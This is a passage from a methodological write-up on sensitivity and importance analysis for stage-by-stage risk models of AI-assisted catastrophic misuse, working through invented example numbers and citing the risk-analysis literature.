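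Engineers have used importance measures for decades to rank the parts of reactors and other systems. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define the main ones for a fault tree, where basic events such as a failed pump combine to cause a "top event" such as a system failure. In a misuse model, the top event is a successful attack and the basic events are the attacker's successes at each stage. The definitions repeatedly use two hypothetical cases, one in which a basic event is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to.

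| Measure | Definition | Value in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Top-event probability if the event is certain, minus its probability if the event is impossible | P / pᵢ |
| Risk achievement worth | Top-event probability if the event is certain, divided by its current value | 1 / pᵢ |
| Risk reduction worth | Current top-event probability, divided by its value if the event is impossible | Infinite |
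| Fussell-Vesely | Chance that a minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given the top event | 1 |

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. A chain has only one, and it contains every stage, so every stage contributes to every successful attack and has a Fussell-Vesely measure of 1. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the identity RRW = 1/(1 − FV), where RRW is risk reduction worth and FV is the Fussell-Vesely measure. When FV is 1, the denominator is zero, which matches the infinite value in the table. Fully blocking any one stage stops the attack. Haugen and Rausand also define criticality importance as the Birnbaum measure times pᵢ / P. This is the elasticity from earlier, and it is also 1 for every stage.

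Only Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth give different values to different stages, and both always rank the stages from least likely to most likely. In the example chain, the Birnbaum values are 0.012 for building, 0.006 for delivery, 0.002 for acquisition, 0.0012 for avoiding detection and 0.00075 for planning. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the overall risk rises when a stage is made certain, which is 20 for building.

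Haugen and Rausand suggest saving effort in a large fault tree by starting with rough estimates, calculating the Birnbaum measures, and spending most of the time finding good data for the events that score highest. In the example chain, an analyst following this advice would focus on building, where the data are already comparatively good. The Birnbaum measure leaves out how uncertain each probability is, although Haugen and Rausand allow that importance should perhaps depend on it. Multiplying the measure by the width of the probability's range corrects this. The results are 0.012 × 0.0225 = 0.00027 for building and 0.006 × 0.48 = 0.00288 for delivery, which are exactly the lengths of their bars in the tornado diagram.

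Other mistakes arise because these measures were developed for machines that people want to keep working. The basic event in a reactor model is usually a failure, which people want to prevent, whereas defenders want the stages of an attack to fail. If an analyst follows the reactor convention and enters "stage fails" as the basic event and "attack fails" as the top event, the model's structure changes, because any single stage failure is now enough to cause the top event. The Birnbaum values stay the same, but the top event has a probability of 0.9994, risk achievement worth falls to 1.0006 for every stage, and the largest risk reduction worth, for building, is only about 1.01. These values are close to 1 because the attack was very likely to fail anyway, and they don't show that the stages are unimportant.

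Even with the right events, the word "worth" can mislead. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommend risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding which existing protections to maintain. A risk achievement worth of 20 for building means that the difficulty of building now keeps the risk at a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. That is a reason to watch for anything that erodes the difficulty, but not to put the next safeguard there, because halving the attacker's chance at any stage halves the risk. Risk reduction worth can't guide that choice either, because it is the same for every stage.

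In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned regulators of further limits, including that a group of components can matter even when none of them does alone. A similar problem arises in the example chain, where raising both acquisition and delivery to certainty multiplies the risk by 33, more than raising building alone can. Single-stage scores can therefore mislead when an AI system helps at several stages at once.

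The committee also called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary. Cut-offs vary, and some reactor applications treat a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely score exceeds 0.1. Every stage of every chain model would exceed that threshold. Gaps in the underlying risk assessment also distort the scores. The committee wanted expert panels to see sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods before deciding what was important.

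### What the sweep leaves out

A one-at-a-time sweep misses interactions, the extra effect of changing several inputs at once. With the assumed AI effects, planning alone adds about 0.00011 to the probability of success, acquisition adds 0.0003 and building adds 0.00012. These sum to 0.00053, but changing all three together adds 0.00068. The other 22% of that increase can't be assigned to any single stage, because each improvement adds more when the others have also happened. Logarithms avoid the problem by measuring ratios. Shapley values instead divide the absolute increase among the inputs by averaging each one's contribution over every order of adding them.

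The omission also makes the result look less uncertain than it is. Saltelli and colleagues found papers that took the lowest and highest outputs from a one-at-a-time sweep as the full range of the result. For the example chain, that range spans a factor of 25 instead of nearly 400. Readers of the narrower range would put the worst case at 0.003, a quarter of its true value.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, make a more general case with geometry. Three inputs can be represented as the three dimensions of a cube, with their central values in the middle. Moving one input to its limit reaches the centre of a face, never a corner. All the points that the sweep visits therefore lie on or inside a sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half the cube. As the number of inputs grows, the corners take up more of the volume, and the sphere's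 share falls to about 16% with five inputs and 0.25% with ten. The sweep explores even less than this, because it visits only the lines through the centre.

Unexplored parts of the input space are a problem to the extent that the analyst doesn't know what the model does there. Saltelli (2016) describes the analyst's position as "total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs vary freely, which is true of a large simulation whose behaviour nobody can predict from its code. The description fits a chain model less well, because the analyst can calculate its value at any corner of the input space with one line of arithmetic.

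To see how common the practice was, Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that other researchers copy influential papers. Removing duplicates left 324 papers, of which 280 contained a usable analysis. They classified 34% as one-at-a-time and 41% as global, meaning that several inputs moved together. In the other 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Their abstract gives a higher figure, 42%, for papers that fail to explore the input space properly. That figure appears to count only analyses with an identifiable method, since their 2017 preprint pairs it with 58% for global methods.

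One-at-a-time analysis is fully adequate only for a linear model, in which changing an input by a given amount always has the same effect on the output. Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the model was linear in just 7% of the papers, while 61% used clearly nonlinear models. The word "false" in their title is still stronger than their evidence supports, because they judged each paper by its method and did not rerun the models to see how many rankings would change.

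They give several reasons why people still use the method. It is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Moving many inputs at once also makes a model more likely to crash, though they count this in favour of global methods, because the crashes expose errors. A less innocent reason, which they take from the economist Edward Leamer, is that accounting honestly for all the uncertainty can produce an embarrassingly wide result, which can tempt modellers to adjust the ranges until the output looks better. In a chain model, such adjustments would change the ranking as well as the spread.

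### When a simple sweep is enough

A chain model is linear in logarithms because ln P is the sum of the logarithms of the stage probabilities. Raising the delivery probability from 0.02 to 0.5 therefore multiplies P by 25, whatever the other stages' probabilities are. If the analyst measures effects as ratios and the inputs vary independently, a one-at-a-time sweep ranks the stages correctly. The analyst still needs global methods, such as variance-based indices, to estimate how much of the total uncertainty each stage accounts for.

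A simple sweep can also test whether a conclusion holds when one doubtful assumption changes. Anterola and colleagues estimate the extra harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks at $67.9 billion a year, using inputs they describe as illustrative, and compare it with a reference level of $1 billion. Their estimate ignores the help that AI gives to defenders, so they also test cases in which defensive AI prevents 25%, 50% or 75% of the harm from common crimes such as phishing. The estimate falls to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion respectively. The steps are equal because the model adds up the harm from different types of attack, so its output is linear in this input. Even if defenders prevented all the common crime, $18.25 billion would remain, which is still above the reference level.

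One more calculation tests a combination of assumptions that the sweep omits. The estimate scales with a figure for worldwide cybercrime losses, which might be only a fifth of the central value. With that lower figure and perfect defence against common crime, the estimate is still about $3.7 billion. The conclusion therefore holds under both unfavourable assumptions, though the other inputs stay at their illustrative values.

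The simple sweep does become an unreliable way to rank stages when a model adds up several types of attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one type of attack causes 30 expected deaths a year and another causes 70. Doubling the probability of any stage adds 30 deaths in the first type and 70 in the second, so the second type's stages rank higher. Now suppose that the true probability of successful delivery in the first type is five times its central value. That type then causes 150 expected deaths a year, and doubling any of its other stages adds 150, so those stages now rank above the second type's. An analyst who keeps delivery at its central value while testing the other stages will not see this reversal.

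## Varying all stages together

Global sensitivity analysis varies every input at once, so the ranking of inputs doesn't depend on fixing the others at particular values. The analyst runs an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, then estimates how much of the variation in the output is associated with each input. Methods differ mainly in what they count as variation, which risk analysts have long disagreed about. Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, compared three ways to measure how much an event in a fault tree adds to the uncertainty about the top event, and found advantages and disadvantages in each. The calculations below assume that the inputs vary independently, which real stage probabilities often don't.

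### Sobol indices

The most widely used measures take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol and treat variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a perfect study revealed the true value of one input. The variance of the output would usually fall, by an amount that depends on what the study found. The first-order index is the average fall, as a share of the original variance:

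**Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)**

Y is the output, xᵢ is one input, and E[Y | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ is known and the other inputs still vary.

The total index reverses the thought experiment. The analyst learns every input except one, and the index is the share of the variance that remains on average:

**Tᵢ = E(Var[Y | every input except xᵢ]) / Var(Y)**

The first-order and total indices differ when inputs interact. The variance splits into one part for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on, which makes 31 parts for five inputs. *Influence of passenger head-position uncertainty on infection risk predictions* (2026) gives the count as 2ᵏ − 1 for k inputs. This passes a million at 20 inputs, so analysts usually report only two numbers per input. The first-order index contains the input's own part. The total index adds every interaction involving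 that input. An interaction between two stages therefore counts towards both stages' total indices, and the total indices can sum to more than 100%.

*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) recommends first-order indices for finding which input's true value, once known, would reduce the uncertainty most, and total indices for finding which inputs the analyst can safely fix at an arbitrary value. A low first-order index is not enough reason to fix an input, because the input may still matter in combination with others.

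### Estimating the indices

Computing the indices directly from their definitions requires a nested simulation, with an inner set of draws for each fixed value of an input. The "pick-freeze" method avoids this. The analyst draws two independent sets of N samples, A and B, and for each input builds a hybrid set by copying A and replacing that input's values with the ones from B. A hybrid sample and its partner in A differ only in that input, so half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by the output variance, estimates the total index. The hybrid sample and its partner in B share only that input, so the correlation between their outputs estimates the first-order index.

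With p inputs, the method takes N(p + 2) runs, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls this number of runs the main practical limitation of Sobol indices. For the invented example chain, N = 10,000 means 70,000 runs, which a laptop finishes almost instantly because each run is four multiplications. The number of runs matters for larger simulations, such as one that follows thousands of attackers over time.

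Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested how far an analyst can reduce the number of model evaluations. They used a model of how metals behave under stress, with ten uncertain inputs, and treated the results from two million evaluations as the truth. An emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, reproduced the main results after training on 1,000 evaluations. A popular direct method was unreliable with 1,000 evaluations and became more accurate than the emulator only after tens of thousands.

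Analysts who have already run a simulation may not need new runs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes rank-based estimators that recover all the first-order indices from a single ordinary sample. If a research group published the draws behind its risk estimate, an outsider could calculate the indices without access to the model.

### Morris screening

When a model is too slow for thousands of runs, the analyst can start with a cheaper method that Max Morris published in 1991. It is a one-at-a-time sweep repeated from many random starting points:

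1. The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and picks a random point on a grid.
2. The analyst moves one input by a fixed step, records the change in the output divided by the step (the "elementary effect"), and leaves the input at its new value.
3. The analyst does the same for each remaining input, in random order.
4. The analyst repeats the whole path from several other starting points.

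Each path requires one more model run than there are inputs. The mean of an input's elementary effects measures its overall influence, though many analysts average the absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The standard deviation of the effects measures how much the input's influence depends on the starting point. This dependence can come from interactions with other inputs or from the input's own effect being nonlinear, and the method can't distinguish the two.

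Francom and Nachtsheim needed only 44 runs to screen their ten inputs. The three inputs that stood out also had the three largest first-order Sobol indices.

In the example chain, raising acquisition from 0.15 to 0.6 adds 0.00009 to the chance of success if the other four stages are at their lowest values, and 0.0088 if they are at their highest. Varying acquisition alone, with the other stages at their central values, would not reveal this 95-fold difference. A chain takes so little compute that its inputs do not need screening, but Morris screening would suit a model with hundreds of inputs, where the aim is to discard most of them. It ranks inputs roughly but does not estimate how much of the uncertainty each one contributes.

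### Exact indices for a chain

A chain model with independent inputs can be solved by hand. Because ln P is a sum of independent terms, its variance is the sum of the stages' log variances, and each stage's share is its own log variance divided by that total. There are no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal. A log-uniform input whose highest value is r times its lowest has a log variance of (ln r)² / 12, so the shares are proportional to (ln r)². With r = 25 for delivery and r = 4 for acquisition, delivery's share is about 5.4 times acquisition's.

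On the raw scale, where the output is P itself, the key quantity is the coefficient of variation c, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the analyst learns pᵢ, the expected product is pᵢ times the means of the other stages. As a fraction of the squared mean of P, the variance of this expected product is cᵢ². The variance of P, as the same kind of fraction, follows from multiplying the average squares of the stages:

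**Var(P) / mean² = (1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + cₖ²) − 1**

Call the right-hand side V. The indices are then:

**Sᵢ = cᵢ² / V**

**Tᵢ = cᵢ² × (the product of 1 + cⱼ² over all the other stages) / V**

*Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) derives the same variance components for products in general and concludes that each factor's coefficient of variation determines its importance. For a log-uniform input, c² = (ln r)(r + 1) / (2(r − 1)) − 1, so c² is 0.744 for delivery, 0.155 for acquisition and 0.0165 for each of the other three stages. V is then 1.116, so the standard deviation of P is slightly larger than its mean.

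| Stage | Share of log variance | First-order index, raw scale | Total index, raw scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 80.4% | 66.6% | 80.9% |
| Acquire | 14.9% | 13.9% | 25.5% |
| Plan | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Build | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Avoid detection | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

The first-order indices on the raw scale sum to 85% of the variance. The other 15% comes from interactions, about two thirds of it from the interaction between delivery and acquisition, because the largest products occur when both are high.

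Interactions grow quickly as an analyst adds inputs with wide ranges. Suppose the number of attempts per year is also log-uniform, over a factor of 100, and the output is successes per year. Interactions then make up 42% of the raw variance. The number of attempts has a first-order index of 34% and a total index of 72%, so its share of the uncertainty has no single value on this scale. On the log scale, its share is 62%.

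### Choosing between the two scales

A log-scale index apportions uncertainty about the risk's order of magnitude, so a tenfold error counts the same whether the estimate is too high or too low, and whether the risk is tiny or large. A raw-scale index apportions uncertainty about the amount of harm, so an error that adds a thousand expected deaths counts far more than one that removes ten.

Rare high values therefore account for much of the variance on the raw scale. For the delivery stage alone, the highest tenth of draws contributes 48% of the raw variance and the lowest tenth contributes 10%. On the log scale, each contributes 24%.

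Both scales rank the stages of the example chain in the same order. They always will when every input is log-uniform, because both measures rise with the width of the range. With other distributions, the rankings can differ. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth stage and assigns a 90% chance that its probability is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 0.001. Its log variance is 3.5, four times that of delivery, so it ranks first on the log scale. Its squared coefficient of variation is only 0.11, so it ranks below acquisition on the raw scale. If the lower value were exactly zero, the log variance would be undefined.

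This kind of doubt arose among Righetti's survey respondents, who were split over whether a workable design for an epidemic virus exists. That disagreement could easily rank as the most important uncertainty in the model when analyzed on a log scale, but near the bottom on a raw scale. Readers therefore need to know which scale a ranking uses.

The choice of scale matters less when the output varies less. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) reports indices on both scales for a groundwater model and states that their trends should be similar. This is reasonable because the output's standard deviation was about half its mean. The outputs of catastrophic-misuse models usually vary more than that relative to their means.

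Some analysts take logarithms of the output just to make the estimates more stable, then discuss the results as if they applied to the original output. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) warn in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* that this can mislead. Transforming the output improves numerical accuracy, but the results apply to the original scale only if such transformations leave the sensitivity measure unchanged, which is not true of Sobol indices.

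### Measures that use the whole distribution

Variance reduces all the uncertainty to one number, and Borgonovo (2006), in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*, used an example to show that this number does not always reflect what a decision maker is uncertain about. His alternative, delta, compares whole distributions. The analyst takes the probability density of the output, f(y), then fixes one input at some value and takes the density again. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the input's possible values:

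**δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy ]**

Delta runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the output doesn't depend on the input. Stretching or squeezing the output axis changes both curves in the same way, so delta is the same for P and ln P, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a scale. It also works when inputs are correlated. Murray and colleagues use delta for their nine models of cyberattacks.

Switching measures can change how the inputs rank. In Francom and Nachtsheim's metal model, one input explained about 70% of the variance by itself. It still ranked first under delta, but by a smaller margin, and the second and third inputs swapped places. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) reports a larger disagreement. Where that model's output had a heavy tail, the Sobol indices ranked wind speed far ahead of humidity. Delta ranked wind speed first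 by a smaller margin, and two other whole-distribution measures ranked humidity first. Fixing the wind speed removed the tail, and with it most of the variance. Misuse models also have heavy tails, so an analyst who reports only Sobol indices on the raw scale should expect a similar distortion.

Delta has drawbacks too. Its values are not shares of anything, so a delta of 0.3 is hard to explain to someone who has to act on it. Rahman (2015), in *The f-Sensitivity Index*, notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure the distance between two densities, and that indices based on such distances are generally harder to compute than Sobol's. Delta also gives equal weight to changes anywhere in the distribution, including the low end, which may not matter to a policymaker.

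### Whether the risk exceeds a limit

For a catastrophe, people often want to know whether the risk is above some level they would refuse to accept. Uncertainty far below that level hardly matters to them, even if it covers several orders of magnitude. Analysts can replace the model's output with 1 when the risk exceeds that level and 0 when it doesn't, then calculate Sobol indices as usual. Engineers call this target sensitivity analysis. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) distinguishes it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which studies what drives the output only among cases above that level.

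Suppose the limit for the example chain is a success probability of 0.003 per attempt. No bar in the tornado diagram goes past 0.003, but when all five stages vary together, 5.9% of draws exceed it. (This percentage describes the analyst's doubt about the success probability. It isn't the chance that an attack succeeds.)

| Stage | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
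| Deliver | 27% | 88% | 52% |
| Acquire | 8% | 64% | 30% |
| Plan | 0.7% | 21% | 6% |
| Build | 0.7% | 21% | 6% |
| Avoid detection | 0.7% | 21% | 6% |

The first-order indices sum to only 37%, so interactions account for the other 63%. Owen and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no output may involve interactions of all orders even when the original model had none. A chain of stages written in logarithms is such a model, because the stages' logarithms simply add. Delivery has a first-order index of 27% and a total index of 88%, and with a gap that wide we can learn little from the Sobol indices about how much of the variance to attribute to it.

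Shapley effects apply Shapley values to variance. They divide the variance from interactions fairly among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the analyst might learn them. The resulting shares always sum to 100% and remain usable when inputs are correlated.

For P itself on the raw scale, the Shapley effects are 74% for delivery, 20% for acquisition and about 2% for each of the other three stages. Using the limit lowers delivery's share because delivery alone cannot push P above it. At its highest value, delivery multiplies the median by five, which brings P to exactly 0.003, so the other stages together must raise P further. A higher limit makes the shares even more equal. As the limit approaches the largest possible product, about 0.012, every stage's share approaches a fifth, because P gets that high only if all five stages are near the top of their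 ranges.

The choice of limit therefore affects the ranking and needs to be justified. A yes-or-no output also treats a risk just over the limit the same as one four times as large. If the aim is to estimate expected deaths, the mean is still the right quantity. As a middle option, Owen and colleagues offer indices that replace the square in the variance with a higher power, which gives more weight to extremes without a cut-off. With the fourth power, the interaction between delivery and acquisition accounts for 37% of the example chain's total, more than the 33% for delivery alone.

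Rare events take many runs to simulate. According to Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, plain Monte Carlo needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs to estimate a probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error. The example chain needs only about 1,600 runs, but it would need 100 million if one draw in a million exceeded the limit. The Shapley effects are harder to estimate than the probability itself. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) reports that plain Monte Carlo estimates of them become more erratic as the event gets rarer. It uses importance sampling instead, which draws more cases near or beyond the limit and then corrects for the oversampling.

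Monteiro and colleagues compare each input's distribution among the draws that exceeded the limit with its original distribution. The more the two differ, the more the input matters. In the example chain, the geometric mean of the delivery probability is 0.38 among draws above 0.003, compared with 0.10 across all draws. For acquisition the figures are 0.46 and 0.30, and for building they are 0.052 and 0.050.

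Monteiro and colleagues also applied the method to a forest fire model with ten inputs, using 5,400 cases in which the fire exceeded a limit that it passed about once in 10,000 draws. Three ways of estimating the distributions gave similar Shapley effects, but all three missed the reference values. They suggest that the estimators may share an error, or that too few orderings of the inputs were sampled. The fire model had fully specified input distributions, which a misuse model never has, so agreement among three methods on a ranking of attack stages would be weak evidence that the ranking is right.

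### Only the uncertainty that went in

All these measures divide up the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model. Building, the hardest stage of the example chain, has the same indices as planning, which usually succeeds. If building were a hundred times harder, with a range of 0.0004 to 0.000625, the absolute risk would be a hundred times smaller, but building's log variance and coefficient of variation would not change, and neither would any figure in the first table.

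Building would rank first if the analyst instead fixed each stage's success probability at its median and simulated whether each stage succeeds or fails, with an output of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The total indices are then 95% for building, 90% for delivery, 70% for acquisition, 50% for avoiding detection and 20% for planning. Owen and colleagues find the same pattern in a test function that equals 1 only when every input falls within its own small interval, where the input with the smallest interval is the most important. The formula for the index is the same as in the earlier tables, but here it apportions variation due to chance rather than lack of knowledge. If a simulation draws both at once and reports a single set of indices, the reader can't separate the two rankings.

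A stage can therefore have an index near zero because good evidence has narrowed its range, or because an analyst guessed a narrow range. An input that the analyst fixed at a single value has an index of exactly zero, even if the value is wrong.

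## Dependence between stages and the choice of stage boundaries

The indices in the last section assume that the inputs vary independently. In a misuse model this assumption can fail in two ways, and each needs its own correction. Attackers who succeed at one stage may be more likely to succeed at the next, which is a dependence between events. An analyst who has underestimated one stage has probably underestimated others, which is a shared error in the estimates.

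### The same attackers pass every stage

Suppose one in ten would-be attackers is skilled, and the skilled ones always pass two stages that everyone else fails. Each stage then has a 10% success rate across all attackers. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true probability is 10% because the same people pass each stage. With five such stages, the true probability is still 10%, but the product is one in 100,000.

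Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* analyses the case of the Clarks, a family with two crib deaths. A paediatrician estimating the chance of two such deaths in one family made the mistake of multiplying the probabilities as if the deaths were independent. The result is too low if a first death makes a second more likely, as it would in a family with an inherited condition.

Conditional stage probabilities account for dependence between stages as long as the mix of attackers reaching each stage stays the same. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled enough to pass both stages, and the rest would fail either one. The first stage then has a success probability of 0.1, the second has a conditional probability of 1, and their product correctly gives 10% overall success. But sensitivity analyses often test changes that alter who reaches the later stages. If AI lets everyone pass the first stage,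 a sweep that raises the first probability from 0.1 to 1 and holds the second at 1 predicts that overall success rises to 100%. In fact, 90% of the people reaching the second stage are now unskilled, so its success rate drops to 10% and overall success stays at 10%.

Doubling a stage probability doubles the risk only if the additional actors who pass that stage do as well at later stages as those who would have passed it anyway. Righetti made a rough allowance for this by leaving operational success unchanged in his scenario, but most sweeps include no such allowance.

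### The estimates are wrong together

Even with the right conditional probabilities, the analyst's errors may all point the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system's capabilities tend to move in tandem, so a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If the analyst has underestimated the system at one of those stages, the estimate for the other is probably too low as well. Experts add shared errors of their own, because a pessimist tends to be pessimistic about every stage. (A simulation can preserve that pattern by taking all the values in one run from a single expert, as the study of nine kinds of cyberattack does.)

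Election forecasters faced this problem in 2016, when, according to Quanta Magazine (2016), a systemic polling error underestimated support for Donald Trump by two to six percentage points in key states. A forecaster who treated the states' errors as independent would have expected some of them to cancel.

The effect on a chain is large. Take five stages whose logarithms each have variance σ², and give every pair a correlation of 0.5. There are 20 ordered pairs, so the log variance of the product is:

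**5σ² + 20 × 0.5σ² = 15σ²**

Independent stages would give 5σ², a third as much. Suppose each stage has a median of 5% and a log-normal distribution whose middle 90% spans a factor of 10. The middle 90% of the product then spans a factor of about 170 if the stages are independent and about 7,500 if they are correlated. The median is the same, but the mean is more than ten times as high when the stages are correlated, because high draws tend to coincide. Expected harm depends on the mean, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will understate it as well as the uncertainty.

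In the invented example chain the same correlation raises the log variance by only 87%, because delivery already accounts for most of it.

### What it costs to model dependence

A model with five parameters has ten pairwise correlations, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues use these counts to explain why most current models assume independence, usually without justification. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between event probabilities. Several remedies exist, but all of them require numerical inputs.

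The most direct method is conditional elicitation. To capture dependence between events, the analyst asks what share of the attackers who finished building would go on to deliver. To capture shared error, the analyst asks how the expert would revise their own estimates, for example how their range for delivery would change if a trial showed that building succeeds twice as often as they thought. Even if the analyst distinguishes only a high and a low value for each earlier stage, five stages take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions instead of five.

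A latent capability variable takes fewer. The analyst adds an unobserved quantity C, standing for how capable the AI system really is, and lets every stage depend on it:

**ln pᵢ = mᵢ + bᵢC + eᵢ**

Here mᵢ is the central value, bᵢ is how strongly the stage depends on capability, and eᵢ is an error that affects only that stage. Five values of b replace ten correlations. With C fixed, the stages are independent again and the earlier methods apply. If C accounts for half the log variance of each of five equally uncertain stages, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and C accounts for 83% of the log variance of the product. The largest source of uncertainty is then C, which a ranking of stages would leave out. But nobody has measured the b values, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such added parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of introducing them.

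Bayesian networks extend the same idea to many causes, including the defender's precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends them partly because an analyst can use new evidence about one part to update the whole network. However, each variable's probability table grows exponentially with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

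Touzet and colleagues also list copulas among the tools for AI risk. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without altering any of them, so each stage keeps the range the experts gave it. With the common Gaussian version, the analyst draws five correlated normal numbers, one per stage, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the stage's distribution. The analyst must specify a correlation for every pair of stages, and these correlations must be consistent with one another. If planning and building have a correlation of 0.9, and so do building and delivery, then the correlation between planning and delivery must be at least 0.62.

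The Gaussian copula has a further drawback for modeling catastrophes, because the dependence between inputs weakens at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, when one input is in the top 5% of its distribution, the other is in its own top 5% about 24% of the time. For the top 0.1%, the figure is only about 5%. The worst outcomes of a chain occur when several stages are extreme at once. The choice of copula matters most in those cases, and evidence to check it is hardest to find there.

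Given these difficulties, it seems sensible to start with a cruder test that runs the simulation with every correlation at 0, then at 0.5, then at 1. For the example chain, the log variance is 1.87 times its value at 0 when the correlations are 0.5, and 2.74 times when they are 1. If all three runs lead to the same decision, positive correlations of this simple kind probably don't need a more elaborate model.

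### Ranking correlated stages

Monteiro and colleagues explain that when inputs are correlated, the variance no longer splits in a unique way, so a Sobol index is no longer the percentage of variance that an input explains. The table shows the example chain on the log scale with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of stages. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed with the same variances as before.

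| Stage | Share if independent | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 80.4% | 87% | 26% | 45% |
| Acquire | 14.9% | 56% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Plan | 1.5% | 42% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Build | 1.5% | 42% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Avoid detection | 1.5% | 42% | 0.5% | 12% |

The first-order indices sum to 270%. Planning has a narrow range, but learning its true value would remove 42% of the log variance on average, because it would also change the estimates for delivery and the other stages. The total index for delivery is only 26%, because knowing the other four stages already reveals a good deal about it. With independent inputs, an input's total index can never be lower than its first-order index.

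Analysts prefer Shapley effects here because they still sum to 100%. Monteiro and colleagues point out that Shapley effects can't separate an input's interactions from its correlations, and that they can give a positive share to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, an AI benchmark score that appears nowhere in the formula would get a share if it were correlated with the stages. Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, because the exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs.

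The stages keep their order in the table only because every pair has the same correlation. If planning and delivery have a correlation of 0.8 and all the other stages are independent, planning's Shapley effect is 30% and acquisition's is 13%. This one assumed correlation moves planning from joint last to second. An analyst who publishes a Shapley ranking should therefore publish the correlations with it.

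### Splitting and merging stages

The formula does not determine where one stage ends and the next begins. Two analysts can describe the same attack using the same evidence, but divide it into stages at different points and so rank the stages differently.

Delivery has the widest range in the example chain, spanning a factor of 25. Suppose an analyst splits it into three equally uncertain steps whose lowest values multiply to the old minimum and whose highest values multiply to the old maximum. Each step then spans a factor of 2.9, so acquisition, which spans a factor of 4, becomes the most uncertain stage. If the analyst also lets the three steps vary independently, the log variance of the whole chain falls by more than half, even though the analyst has no new information. The variance falls because delivery reaches its old maximum only when all three steps are at their highest values together,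 which is unlikely if they are independent. Since the steps actually share the same errors, treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

Rankings by lowest probability are just as sensitive to stage boundaries. Building is the hardest stage at 0.05, but if it is split into two equally hard steps, each has a probability of 0.22, and delivery, at 0.1, becomes the stage least likely to succeed. If the analyst instead combines planning, acquisition and building into one "preparation" stage, its probability is 0.012 and it accounts for all of the assumed AI effect from the earlier sweep. Preparation is then the bottleneck by both lowest probability and largest uplift, while delivery remains the bottleneck by width of range.

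An analyst can avoid some of the effect of stage boundaries by totaling the importance of a fixed block of the attack, such as everything up to the end of building. The total won't depend on how many stages the block contains, provided that the analyst preserves the dependence within it. It also makes sense to put boundaries where the evidence changes. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured a particular set of tasks, so its result needs less adjustment for a stage that matches those tasks than for one that covers only some of them and includes other work.

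Finer models also have drawbacks. They need more data and stronger assumptions about structure, and where the evidence is poor they can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted that current data justify complex models.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The number of stages can also bias the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to the practice of listing stages, giving each a probability and multiplying. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy because it can make almost anything look improbable, including events that later happen.

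Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes the argument with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

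Arbital traces such errors to several habits:

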